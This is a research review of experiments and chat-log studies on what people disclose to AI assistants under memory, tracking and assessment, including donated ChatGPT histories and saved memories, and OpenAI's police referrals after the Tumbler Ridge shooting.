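An average can also hide opposite reactions. If 20 people in 100 disclosed 8 units more to a machine because talking to a person terrifies them, and the other 80 disclosed 2 units less because they make less effort with a machine, the average difference would be zero, even though the 20 disclosed much more. The finding that socially anxious people were less tense with a robot gives some reason to think this happens.

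Outside the laboratory, people can choose whether to talk to a machine. Chin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, found emotional vulnerability in 49.8% of messages about sadness or depression that people sent to SimSimi, an entertainment chatbot, but in only 7.5% of tweets about depression. No experiment has produced a gap nearly that large. But tweets are public, and people had chosen the place that suited what they wanted to say.

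Most of these experiments also covered only a first meeting. In a study by Laban and colleagues, people caring for a sick or disabled relative or friend talked to a robot ten times over five weeks and disclosed more as the weeks went on. The study had no human listener for comparison, so the same might have happened with a friendly stranger. Gratch and colleagues mention an experiment in which patients tried harder over time to look good to a virtual interviewer, while patients using a text-based system tried less hard. People may come to want to impress a machine if it has a face.

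### How far the results apply to current assistants

The experiments that show the clearest advantage for machines are the oldest. The questionnaire studies that Weisband and Kiesler combined ended in 1994, and the virtual interviewer of 2014 used a fixed library of questions and responses. Ho, Hancock and Miner's study also predates ChatGPT. Warren-Smith and colleagues published in 2025, but their chatbots followed a script. In the two 2026 experiments that compared human and machine partners, nobody talked to a working assistant. One used answers that PaLM 2 had produced in February 2024, and the other used a screenshot.

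He Zhang's students talked live with a language model, a preview version from June 2025. They reported both the relief and the lack of effort, which suggests that both still occur. But their interviews had no human comparison, so they do not repeat the 2014 experiment, and it appears that no one has published a repeat with a current assistant. Laban told Dolan in November 2025 that he wanted to repeat the research assistant experiment with language models, more people and sensitive topics.

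The older results could overstate or understate how much people disclose to today's assistants. Current assistants can ask sensible follow-up questions, which forms and Kleinert and colleagues' ready-made partners could not, and this may bring out more detail. But the people who talked to the virtual interviewer in 2014 had probably never used anything like it, and the researchers had told them it preserved their anonymity. ChatGPT users have no such promise and may have read about chats being used in court.

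## Experiments on being remembered, tracked or scored

Most experiments that compare machines with human listeners leave it unclear what will happen to people's words afterwards. A woman who doesn't mind telling a machine about her divorce may still mind a lot if it brings the subject up next week, if a company keeps a copy, or if software grades what she says. Researchers have changed people's beliefs about each of these possibilities and measured the effects, but only the experiments on memory used a chatbot. Those on tracking used news articles and workplace monitoring, and those on scoring mostly used job and college applications.

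### A chatbot that promises to remember or to forget

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, recruited 127 Americans through Prolific to chat with a chatbot twice, about 24 hours apart. Of these, 64 read an opening message that described the chatbot as a friendly companion that would remember what they shared and get to know them. The other 63 read that it was a friendly stranger, and that not remembering what they shared would help it stay free of judgement. In the second session, the companion group also saw their earlier conversation above the new one.

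In one session, the chatbot asked four emotional questions about loneliness and lost relationships. In the other, it asked four factual questions about things like favourite books and recent cooking. Half the participants got the emotional questions first. Everyone got the same questions, and GPT-4o wrote only the short acknowledgements between them. A typical chat lasted about three minutes.

Overall, people were about equally comfortable disclosing to the two chatbots, averaging 5.93 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.65 with the companion. That gap could easily be chance. People were clearly more comfortable with the stranger only when the first conversation was about loneliness (5.92 against 5.20). Those who had chatted about hobbies the day before were about as comfortable discussing loneliness with either chatbot. They also enjoyed that second conversation more with the companion (5.70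 against 4.77) and were keener to keep using it. One of the companion's users said they might have been less open if it had started with their social life. People may find it unsettling when a chatbot they have just met promises to remember everything.

The promise made no detectable difference to how honest people said they had been, how close they felt to the chatbot or how much they wrote. Self-rated honesty averaged about 6.5 out of 7 with both chatbots, which left little room for improvement. People wrote about 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The positive results also call for caution, because Cox and colleagues had six measures and four combinations of session and topic, which makes 24 possible comparisons between the chatbots. About one of these would be expected to be statistically significant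 by chance alone, and the paper reports four. So the promise probably had some effect, but any one of the four results could be a fluke.

The evidence on willingness to disclose comes from participants' written comments, because the researchers did not measure it on a scale. One of the stranger's users "YOLO'd and shared personal info" because the stranger wouldn't remember it. One of the companion's users kept some answers vague, and another left out names. A third thought the companion was getting friendly, but also that "it's just harvesting some info". The researchers chose not to read the conversations, so nobody knows whether the stranger's users revealed more than the companion's users.

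The researchers logged every message in both groups to fix faults and count words. One participant who used the "stranger" chatbot had felt able to be honest because their thoughts "were not collected and saved". This participant was wrong, having confused what the chatbot remembered with what the researchers stored.

It is hard to say how much of the effect came from memory, because the opening messages also differed in whether they presented the chatbot as a stranger or a companion, and only the stranger's message mentioned judgement. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the stranger may have put people at ease or the companion may have put them off. One participant was disappointed because the promise to forget led them to expect questions about secrets, but the chatbot asked about hobbies.

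### Six weeks of reminders about tracking

*Dataveillance* is the routine, automated collection and analysis of people's digital traces, such as their searches and clicks. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues tested whether reminders of dataveillance cause a chilling effect. They followed 827 people for six weeks in autumn 2023. The sample was representative of German-speaking Swiss internet users by age, gender and education.

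Every three days, each participant received a notification and then a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would mention the tracking of people's data. When the topic was abortion, for example, some participants read about a new ban in American states, while others read about women deleting their period-tracking apps in case the data was used in connection with the ban. The researchers had told everyone that the study was about online news.

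Participants then said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the topic online. They also said whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it, and if they did, they pasted in a result. For some topics, they either answered a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, or said they weren't comfortable answering it online.

The reminders slightly reduced comfort with all three activities. Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, about half the gap between women and men (0.36). The odds of being comfortable with a search fell by 13%, and the odds of answering the personal question fell by 23%. If 90 people in 100 would normally answer a question, a 23% fall in the odds means about 87 would.

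People gave their answers soon after reading the article, so these figures describe an immediate reaction. It is much less clear whether the reminders add up. People who had received more of them over the six weeks were somewhat less comfortable searching, but not detectably less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. This was a weak test, because nearly everyone received a similar number. With a 70% chance at each of 19 prompts, the average is 13.3 reminders and the standard deviation is

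√(19 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 2,

so very few people would have had fewer than 9 or more than 17. An experiment that sent some people no reminders at all would have been better at detecting a lasting effect, but the researchers say that a separate control group was not feasible.

There is also some doubt about why the reminders worked. They raised people's agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, much less than they lowered comfort with sharing opinions. The story about period-tracking apps also describes people who fear what could happen to them because of their data, so some readers may have been reacting to that danger rather than to a general sense of being watched. Knowing about data collection may not be enough by itself to change what people do. Festic and colleagues cite an experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder with 500 Austrian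 students, in which teaching people about data collection had no significant effect on their behavior.

The following spring, the researchers invited 33 of the participants to five focus groups. They had planned to compare people who had shown a chilling effect with people who hadn't, but found nobody who hadn't, so they compared more affected people with less affected ones. Hardly anyone had noticed a difference between the articles, and nobody had guessed the purpose of the study. Everyone in the groups said they adjusted what they did online, sometimes only by thinking twice.

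Some participants believed they held back less in the experiment than in daily life because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues conclude that their results probably understate the real effect. That is plausible, although people who have just seen their own results in a study of self-censorship may be inclined to agree that they censor themselves.

### Why people accept tracking software in some experiments and resist it in others

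The Swiss articles were about data collection in general. In workplace experiments, it matters whether a person or a program examines the data, but two pairs of researchers found opposite preferences.

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 people and found that they preferred being tracked by software to being tracked by a person. In one, 117 students chose how an app would track them during a test, and about 79% picked the version controlled by an algorithm over one with a human analyst. In another, 215 business students compared two job offers. Both employers used badges to track social interactions, but an algorithm handled the data at one and an analyst handled it at the other. The students preferred the job with the algorithm (3.54 against 2.66 out of 7), where they expected to feel freer and worry less about negative judgement.

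Both of those scores are below the midpoint of the scale, so the students were not keen on either job. In a later experiment, 82% of people liked the idea of a job with no monitoring, while 47% liked the idea of a job monitored by an algorithm and about 41% liked the idea of one monitored by a person.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people resisted monitoring by software more than monitoring by a person. In one of their four experiments, 157 students came up with ideas for theme parks in groups over Zoom, while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", an account the researchers had made for the study, monitored them. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that it had not come up with enough ideas. When the students then worked alone, those with the AI monitor produced 6.1 ideas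 on average, compared with 8.4 for those with a human monitor. About 31% of the students with the AI monitor criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the others.

The assistant had delivered the message aloud and left the call in between, while the feed had sent its message in writing and stayed on the call. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people without these differences. The gap narrowed but remained, at 6.2 ideas against 7.7.

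Schlund and Zitek suggest that the purpose of the monitoring matters. Each pair of researchers ran an experiment that varied the purpose and who analysed the data. The table uses scales from 1 to 7, with higher scores more favourable to the monitoring.

| Experiment | Purpose | Measure | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raveendhran and Fast: 1,101 people imagined wearing a badge that tracked social interactions | Feedback only | Acceptance | 3.28 | 2.81 |
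| | Business and personnel decisions | Acceptance | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Schlund and Zitek: 814 people imagined a telephone sales job with monitored calls | Feedback only | Feeling of autonomy | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| | Evaluation | Feeling of autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 |

In the sales job, people felt less free when monitored by software than by a person only when the purpose was evaluation. But people with the badges still preferred software when their employer would use the data for personnel decisions, so a difference in purpose can't fully explain why the results differ.

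The role of the software may matter more. In the badge experiment, it analysed social interactions and the company made the decisions, whereas in the sales job it judged the work itself. Having a program count how often someone talks to colleagues spares them the embarrassment of having a person do the counting. Rating a sales call requires understanding what happened in it, and people often doubt that an algorithm can take context into account. One student complained that "the AI monitor went off" while people were still trying to think. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) similarly argues that loss of context is a key influence on how workers respond to such systems.

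If this is right, people may prefer to have software rather than staff read their chats, yet still resent an automated safety system that mistakes a crime novel for a confession. However, Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before ChatGPT was released. People who have since used assistants that follow a long conversation may have more faith that software can understand context.

### What people emphasise when an AI assesses them

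People who expect to be assessed usually adjust how they present themselves to suit the assessor. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found across 12 studies with 13,342 participants that people described themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions when the assessor was an AI. The researchers attribute this "AI assessment effect" to a belief that AI values analytical traits more than human assessors do.

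In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves as more analytical (6.00 out of 7, compared with 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20, compared with 4.82) than those who expected a human. In another study, the analytical score was 5.42 among people who faced no assessment, 5.60 among those facing a human assessor and 5.85 among those facing an AI. People seem to adjust their self-descriptions for any assessor, but more for an AI.

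In a test with real consequences, the researchers offered places in a paid pool of research participants. The 1,789 applicants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Adding the ranks of the four analytical traits gives a score from 10 (most analytical) to 26 (least analytical). The median was 16 for applicants who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person.

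Participants did say that AI gives more weight to analytical traits (5.79 out of 7, against 4.19 for a human assessor), and those who believed this more strongly presented themselves more analytically. This doesn't show that the belief caused the behaviour, so Goergen and colleagues tried to change the belief. They asked some people to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. In a further study, they told some people that algorithms could, contrary to a mistaken belief, handle emotion and intuition, and asked them why an algorithm might focus on those traits. The table gives median scores on the ranking task, where a lower score is more analytical.

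| Participants | Human assessor | AI assessor | AI assessor, with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20, after questioning their expectations |
| 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21, after considering that AI might value emotion |
| 2,370 | 20 | 18 | 19, with a human making the final decision |

This is good evidence that people tailor their answers to what they think the assessor wants. The result for people who considered AI and emotion is a little odd, though. In a separate test, the same instructions had reduced the belief about AI only to the level people held about human assessors, yet participants presented themselves as less analytical to AI than to a human. They may have taken the instructions as a hint about how to win a place.

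The effect could change who gets a job. If an employer wants people who score above 6 for an analytical approach, a candidate who gives herself 5.8 for a human assessor and 6.2 for an AI gets the job only if an AI assesses her. Goergen and colleagues calculate that this would happen to 27% of their participants with this cut-off. The figure depends on the cut-off, which they chose as an illustration, though they report similar patterns with others. People's scores also vary by chance from one sitting to the next, so some of the 27% might have crossed the line without any change of assessor, and some other candidates would have crossed it in the opposite direction.

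Candidates may also be wrong about which qualities the AI scores highly. A nurse who plays down her warmth to impress an algorithm may lose marks if the hospital has set it to reward warmth. In a representative American sample of 1,166 people, the size of the effect did not vary significantly with AI literacy or familiarity with AI. Of the characteristics tested, only age made a significant difference, with a larger effect in younger people.

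Candidates can also change their behaviour when they only suspect that an algorithm is assessing them. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests without being told whether a human or an algorithm was assessing them. Applicants tended to suspect an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported changing their behaviour more, though the correlation was very weak (0.12).

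In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), Emanuel de Bellis described the finding rather dramatically: "We become what we believe AI wants to see". People changed how they described themselves to an assessor, mostly by less than one point on a seven-point scale. The studies did not follow anyone long enough to find out whether they became more analytical.

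### Changing beliefs about AI with a short video

Goergen and colleagues used a few sentences to change what people thought an AI valued. Broader beliefs about what language models are can also change quickly. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI into four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

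People who had watched the companion video attributed these mental capacities to language models more strongly than the other groups. The machine video, which explained how the models produce text, and the tool video affected people's trust in the models' answers and their feelings about the models, but not their beliefs about mental capacities. A short technical lesson may therefore not be enough to correct folk theories about the models.

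The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people. But participants gave their ratings shortly after watching a video that described language models as having intentions, so some may have just repeated what they heard. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to confide in a model. Someone who comes to think an assistant has intentions might find it easier to talk to, or might start to worry about what it thinks of them.

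### How far the results apply to private chats

The effects found on websites and in hiring might be larger or smaller in a private chat. The Swiss participants gained very little by answering a question about their vaccinations, so in the privacy calculus, a reminder of tracking could stop them by raising the expected loss only slightly. The same rise would not deter someone who stood to gain much more by asking a chatbot about a lump. But exposure of the question about the lump could do more harm, so a reminder might raise the expected loss by much more. People who share an opinion online also usually have an audience, whereas most people who use an assistant have none in mind.

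The hiring results probably depend even more on their setting. Applicants knew that someone would assess them, wanted to be selected and had a theory about how to get selected. A person who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe has no reason to seem analytical. The closest comparison among assistant users may be someone who expects an assistant to refuse a question about poisons and so presents themselves as a novelist or a nurse. People might do this, but the hiring experiments don't show that they do.

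None of these experiments tested whether people ask an ordinary assistant different questions when told that somebody is monitoring them. Cox and colleagues used a chatbot, but it chose the topics, and the researchers did not look at what people revealed. In the 2014 experiment with a virtual interviewer, some participants believed that a person was watching, but the interviewer asked the questions. A user who fears being monitored may never raise a subject, and researchers can detect this only if participants choose what to ask.

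Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 90% of people would normally ask a chatbot about something sensitive, and a notice about monitoring reduced the odds by 23%, as the Swiss reminders did for personal questions. A researcher who observed each person once would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Festic and colleagues needed fewer because they questioned the same people up to 19 times.

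The comparison group would also be hard to arrange. Its members would have to believe that nobody could read their chats, but the researchers would need some record of what they asked. The researchers could deceive them about this, but participants would then be disclosing real secrets because of a false promise. It would be more honest to have software sort the questions by topic on each person's own device and send back only the totals.

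## What conversation records show people disclose

The companies that run AI assistants hold nearly all the records of people's conversations, so outside researchers mostly have to get chats from users. They do this in several ways, and each attracts certain kinds of users and chats.

### How researchers get real chats

Some people publish their chats. Zhiping Zhang's group read ShareGPT conversations, which users had individually chosen to share. ShareLM, a browser plugin, collects people's conversations with open models for a public dataset. Under its terms, which appear in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), contributors are asked to avoid sharing names, email addresses and other sensitive content. Counting the secrets in this dataset would therefore mostly measure how well people followed those instructions.

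*WildChat* (2024) describes a service run by researchers that gave people free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, if they agreed twice to the collection and sharing of their chats. It gathered over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. People may have been more open because they didn't need an account, though the consent notices may also have made them more careful. In a later version of the dataset, with 4.7 million conversations, nearly 95% of users had only one conversation.

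The third source is the user's own chat history. Article 15 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the data that a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 300 ChatGPT users, who requested their histories and donated them for $5, plus up to $7 for a survey and other files. Their dataset, InVivoGPT, has about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. OpenAI's export tool also works outside the EU, and about half the donors lived in the United States. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan used the tool to donate 202,590 conversations.

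A big advantage of donated histories is that people wrote most of the messages before they had heard of the study. But donors must be willing to give strangers years of their chats for a few dollars. Karnam and colleagues also required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so their study, like the interviews, missed people who had tried ChatGPT and given up. Temporary chats and chats that donors had already deleted are probably missing too.

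### How often people reveal something personal

Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for personal data in each message and found it in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual exchanges. Locations, family and friends, health, business projects and feelings came up most often. Disclosure was common in conversations about mental health, but more than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails also contained personal data.

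People disclosed more often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion (in over 35% of exchanges) than when they used it as an adviser or assistant (18% to 20%). But people may turn to a companion when they already have something personal to say, so this doesn't show that companionship causes them to disclose more.

When the researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels for personal data, 79% were right. If 22% of exchanges really contain personal data, a program that always answered "none" would be right 78% of the time, so the true share could be quite different from 22%.

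The share of donors who disclosed something personal rose from between 60% and 70% early on to over 90% by mid-2025. Karnam and colleagues suggest people may have come to trust ChatGPT more. Heavier use could produce the same rise, because the researchers appear to have counted everyone who disclosed something at least once in a given month. Someone who discloses something in 35% of conversations has a 58% chance (1 − 0.65²) of doing so at least once in a month with two conversations, and a 92% chance in a month with six.

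*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) provides the largest count of health disclosures, based on 179,057 of the conversations from the four countries. A language model found personal health information in 21% of them. The most common kind was background such as age, sex or occupation, which users gave to put a health or fitness question in context. Only about 7% of conversations contained something more serious, such as a symptom, the name of a clinic, or a condition like HIV or addiction. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers told the model to assume that any symptom or drug a user mentioned was the user's own unless the user said otherwise.

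### What ended up in ChatGPT's memory

The donated histories also contained ChatGPT's saved memories. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these for 80 InVivoGPT donors. Fifteen donors had none, and the other 65 had 2,050 in total. To find out whether the user had asked for each memory, they searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Only 4% of the memories followed such a request, and the system created the rest without being asked.

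The true share of memories that users asked for is probably not much higher, although a keyword search can miss requests in other words or languages, and most of these donors lived in Europe. Zaman and Hoque searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still found requests behind fewer than 5% of memories. OpenAI stated in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so saving 96% of memories this way didn't break its stated rules, though it matters for consent.

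Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the memories. Names appeared in 41% of those memories, and economic, social or cultural details in a similar share. About 7% of all memories contained data from the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, and health was the most common. Over half of the donors had at least one memory containing specially protected data, even though OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked.

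The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of memories. Most of these memories recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, but one recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

### How well the memories matched the chats

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had written. This figure appears to be the average share of a memory's words that also occurred somewhere in the user's history, which is a weak test. If someone wrote "my sister is allergic to nuts", the mistaken memory "User is allergic to nuts" would still score highly, because every word except "User" appears in the history.

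In their other, better test, GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history. It classified 77% of memories as something the user had stated, or close to it, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana".

The last two groups total about 185 memories, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some were probably correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. But the history given to GPT-4o included earlier memories, so if ChatGPT had saved the same mistake twice, the first copy could have made the second seem well supported.

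A memory the assistant saves can also match the chat but be wrong about the person, because people write fiction, test the system and ask questions for friends. Nobody asked the donors whether the memories saved about them were true.

### Eighty-four highly sensitive memories

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Kiran Garimella analysed 12,112 ChatGPT memories from 766 people who had donated their chat histories. GPT-5 labelled the memories by sensitivity, and about 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Only 84 memories, or 0.7%, were highly sensitive. They came from 46 people, about 6% of the donors, and concerned matters such as addiction, domestic violence, immigration status and mental health crises.

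One memory held a student's database username and password, and another listed six drugs, most with their doses. More than a quarter of the donors had memories that identified someone else, such as a child, a former partner or a coworker. The classification took a few hours and cost less than $10, and Garimella calls it a first pass that may contain errors.

It might seem that the different studies disagree about how much people disclose, but they counted different things.

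| Records | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 135,000 conversations (Karnam and colleagues) | Any personal data | 35% |
| 179,057 conversations (Zaman and Hoque) | Any personal health information, including background such as age | 21% |
| The same conversations | Symptoms, clinics, stigmatised conditions, patient numbers and similar | 7% |
| 2,050 memories (Dash and colleagues) | Specially protected data under the GDPR | 7% |
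| 12,112 memories (Garimella) | Highly sensitive details | 0.7% |

Garimella's analysis and Zaman and Hoque's both found memories for exactly 766 users, so they apparently used the same donors, and neither is an independent check on the other. Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41% of memories but assigned 82% to a risk category for entries with no personal health data, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

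The memory figures depend on what the software saves as well as on what people say. The memories Dash and colleagues studied came from conversations containing 22,971 user messages, only 2,050 of which led to a memory. All these memories came from an older version of the feature. In September 2026 Zaman and Hoque found that OpenAI had replaced the default list of memories with a summary, and that exports no longer seemed to include the entries. These changes may make this kind of study impossible to repeat.

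### Conversations with simulated users

Two studies from October 2026 avoided collecting people's secrets by using language models as the users. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had Claude play each person in a conversation with GPT-5.4 about a difficult time. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to guess 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and depression level.

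In a typical conversation, it found evidence for about nine of the profile's 21 facts and got 76.5% of those right on its first guess, recovering about a third of the profile. The researchers had set up every conversation to be about someone in difficulty, which makes it less surprising that all but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health.

Synthia Wang and colleagues compared the transcripts with real counselling sessions. The real sessions revealed about the same number of facts (9.1 against 9.0), but different ones. The level of depression came up in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, while a person's sex came up in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. The study is good evidence that a model can infer a lot from a short conversation, but poor evidence of what real people tell a chatbot about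 their mental health.

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) asked whether an assistant's memory leads people to reveal more. Their 300 main users were also simulated. Claude Sonnet 5 played people with 24 characteristics from American census records. Each simulated user had 80 conversations with an assistant that could or could not consult notes on the earlier ones. The researchers kept the same kind of notes in both cases and had a model guess the users' characteristics from them.

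By the end, the model guessed about 59% of the characteristics correctly when the assistant had used its memory and 53% when it had not. The extra disclosure came from users responding to what the assistant remembered. For example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant notes it. In a later conversation, the assistant's advice assumes the user works shifts, and the user confirms this and adds a detail, which the assistant also notes. Users disclosed at the same rate in their opening messages with or without memory, and the gap appeared only after the assistant had replied.

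To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of some personal characteristics for ten conversations. Users' later disclosure of those characteristics fell about twice as much as the effect of each mention on the next message would predict. Telling the assistant not to state or assume anything personal unless the user raised it reduced disclosure to about the level without memory, and most of the improvement in the answers remained.

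A pilot study with eight real people had a similar result. Each person had 30 conversations, half with memory on, and the researchers asked them not to state eight facts about themselves, such as their age and occupation. Across the group, a model guessed 31 of these facts correctly for the first time in conversations with memory, and seven in conversations without it. All eight people showed the same pattern, but the group is too small to estimate the size of the effect.

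The simulation also leaves out alarm, the reaction that matters most here. Unlike Claude, a real person may have a job to lose or a husband who might pick up the phone. That person may be alarmed when an assistant brings up last month's conversation, and then say less. Some of Cox and colleagues' participants kept their answers vague with a chatbot that promised to remember. The loop and the alarm could both occur, in different people or in the same person on different subjects.

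### The questions nobody typed

Suppose 40 of 1,000 users ask an assistant about an unwanted pregnancy. Perhaps only 40 had the question and all of them asked it. Or perhaps 200 had it and 160 kept quiet because they feared that someone would read it. The records would be identical in both cases. If H is the number of people who have a question and a is the share of them who ask it, a log reveals only the product

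H × a = 40,

and no amount of extra data of the same kind will separate the two.

A high rate of disclosure is not evidence that people feel unwatched, because conversation records don't show what people chose not to say. Health's share of InVivoGPT conversations was 33% larger under GPT-4o than under the older GPT-3.5, but it might have grown more if nobody had worried about privacy. It is nearly as hard to tell when people disclose only part of the truth. A man who writes "a friend of mine drinks too much" when he means himself leaves a record about a friend. People who delete sensitive questions, as some account sharers did in Song and colleagues' study, also delete the evidence that they asked.

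Researchers can tell what people withhold from a chatbot only if they have some idea of what those people could have said, so one method is to supply the sensitive information. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports a study in which ten people used a chatbot on tasks whose materials contained such information. Eight shared most of it, one held a little back, and one barely used the chatbot. When a panel flagged sensitive details in their messages, four people removed some by hand before sending. But people may be less careful with invented secrets than with their own.

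Another method is to compare a person's chats with what they asked elsewhere. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) collected ChatGPT chats and Google and YouTube search histories from 212 Indian donors. Records like these could reveal a question that someone typed into Google but never asked ChatGPT. However, they might have used Google out of habit, and someone afraid of being watched may avoid both.

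People choose when to open a temporary chat, so comparing a person's temporary chats with their saved ones would not reliably show whether the setting makes them more open. If people reserve temporary chats for embarrassing questions, those chats will contain more secrets even if the setting makes nobody more open. A researcher would have to randomly assign the weeks in which each person used temporary chats, and keep the use of existing memories the same throughout. The researcher would also need another way to record the topics, since temporary chats would not be in the history. No such study appears to have been published.

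A sudden change in what people believe about surveillance can serve as a natural experiment. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney describes realising that Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance offered a chance to study chilling effects as they happened. Penney later found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the leaks. Because the articles had not changed, the fall suggested that some people were avoiding them.

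The donated ChatGPT histories span several events that may have changed what people disclose, including the 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats. A researcher could compare how the numbers of sensitive and ordinary questions changed after the news. For example, sensitive questions might fall from 50 to 46 a week while ordinary ones rise from 500 to 550. If sensitive questions had also risen by 10%, there would have been 55 a week, so the shortfall is nine, or about 16%.

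Those nine might have moved to temporary chats or another company's assistant. A new model released in the same month could also change what people ask, and many users would never have heard of the court order. There appears to be no published before-and-after study of this kind using chat records.

A better design might borrow from Festic and colleagues, who sent people reminders about tracking at random times but measured only how comfortable they felt. A researcher could send similar reminders to ChatGPT users for some months and ask for their chat histories only at the end. If sensitive questions became rarer in the days after a reminder, that would be evidence that people were holding back in their own chats, on subjects they had chosen.

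## Chats that reached police and courts, and the effect on oversight

On February 10, 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for concerning behaviour and shut it down in June 2025, but had not told the police. The company later apologised.

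The news showed that OpenAI had noticed this user about eight months before the attack, and that it doesn't report every user it considers dangerous. This would have surprised both people who thought nobody checks these chats and people who thought OpenAI reports every such user.

### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a two-stage review. Software first scans what people write and how they behave on the service, using tools that sort messages by type and recognise copies of known files. Trained staff then assess whatever the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying what the person meant.

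If staff find a serious enough breach of the rules, OpenAI closes the account, and the user can appeal. Most cases end there. Staff pass a smaller number on for deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a date.

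By OpenAI's account, the police become involved only when other people are at risk. For users who may harm themselves, the company describes offering crisis lines, encouraging them to contact professionals or relatives and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help. Someone who believes that admitting to suicidal thoughts will bring the police is therefore probably wrong about OpenAI's normal practice, but the belief could still stop them from disclosing those thoughts.

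It is unclear whether the Tumbler Ridge account would have met the April test. Eight months is a long time for a risk to remain imminent, though OpenAI calls its criteria flexible. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company about its dealings with the shooter, and in September the commissioner ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

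The province has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*), and several victims and families have filed their own suits. Such lawsuits give a company a reason to report more people, including some who pose no danger.

Even very accurate screening would flag many harmless people, because so few users are planning an attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 users out of 100 million are planning one and say so in their chats. Software that flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would produce 90 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones. If reviewers then passed on 90% of the correct flags and only 0.1% of the wrong ones, the police would receive 81 correct referrals and about 100 wrong ones. OpenAI does not appear to have published its error rates.

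### Over 200 referrals in three months

In a post on October 30, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the post gives no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has reported more people since Tumbler Ridge.

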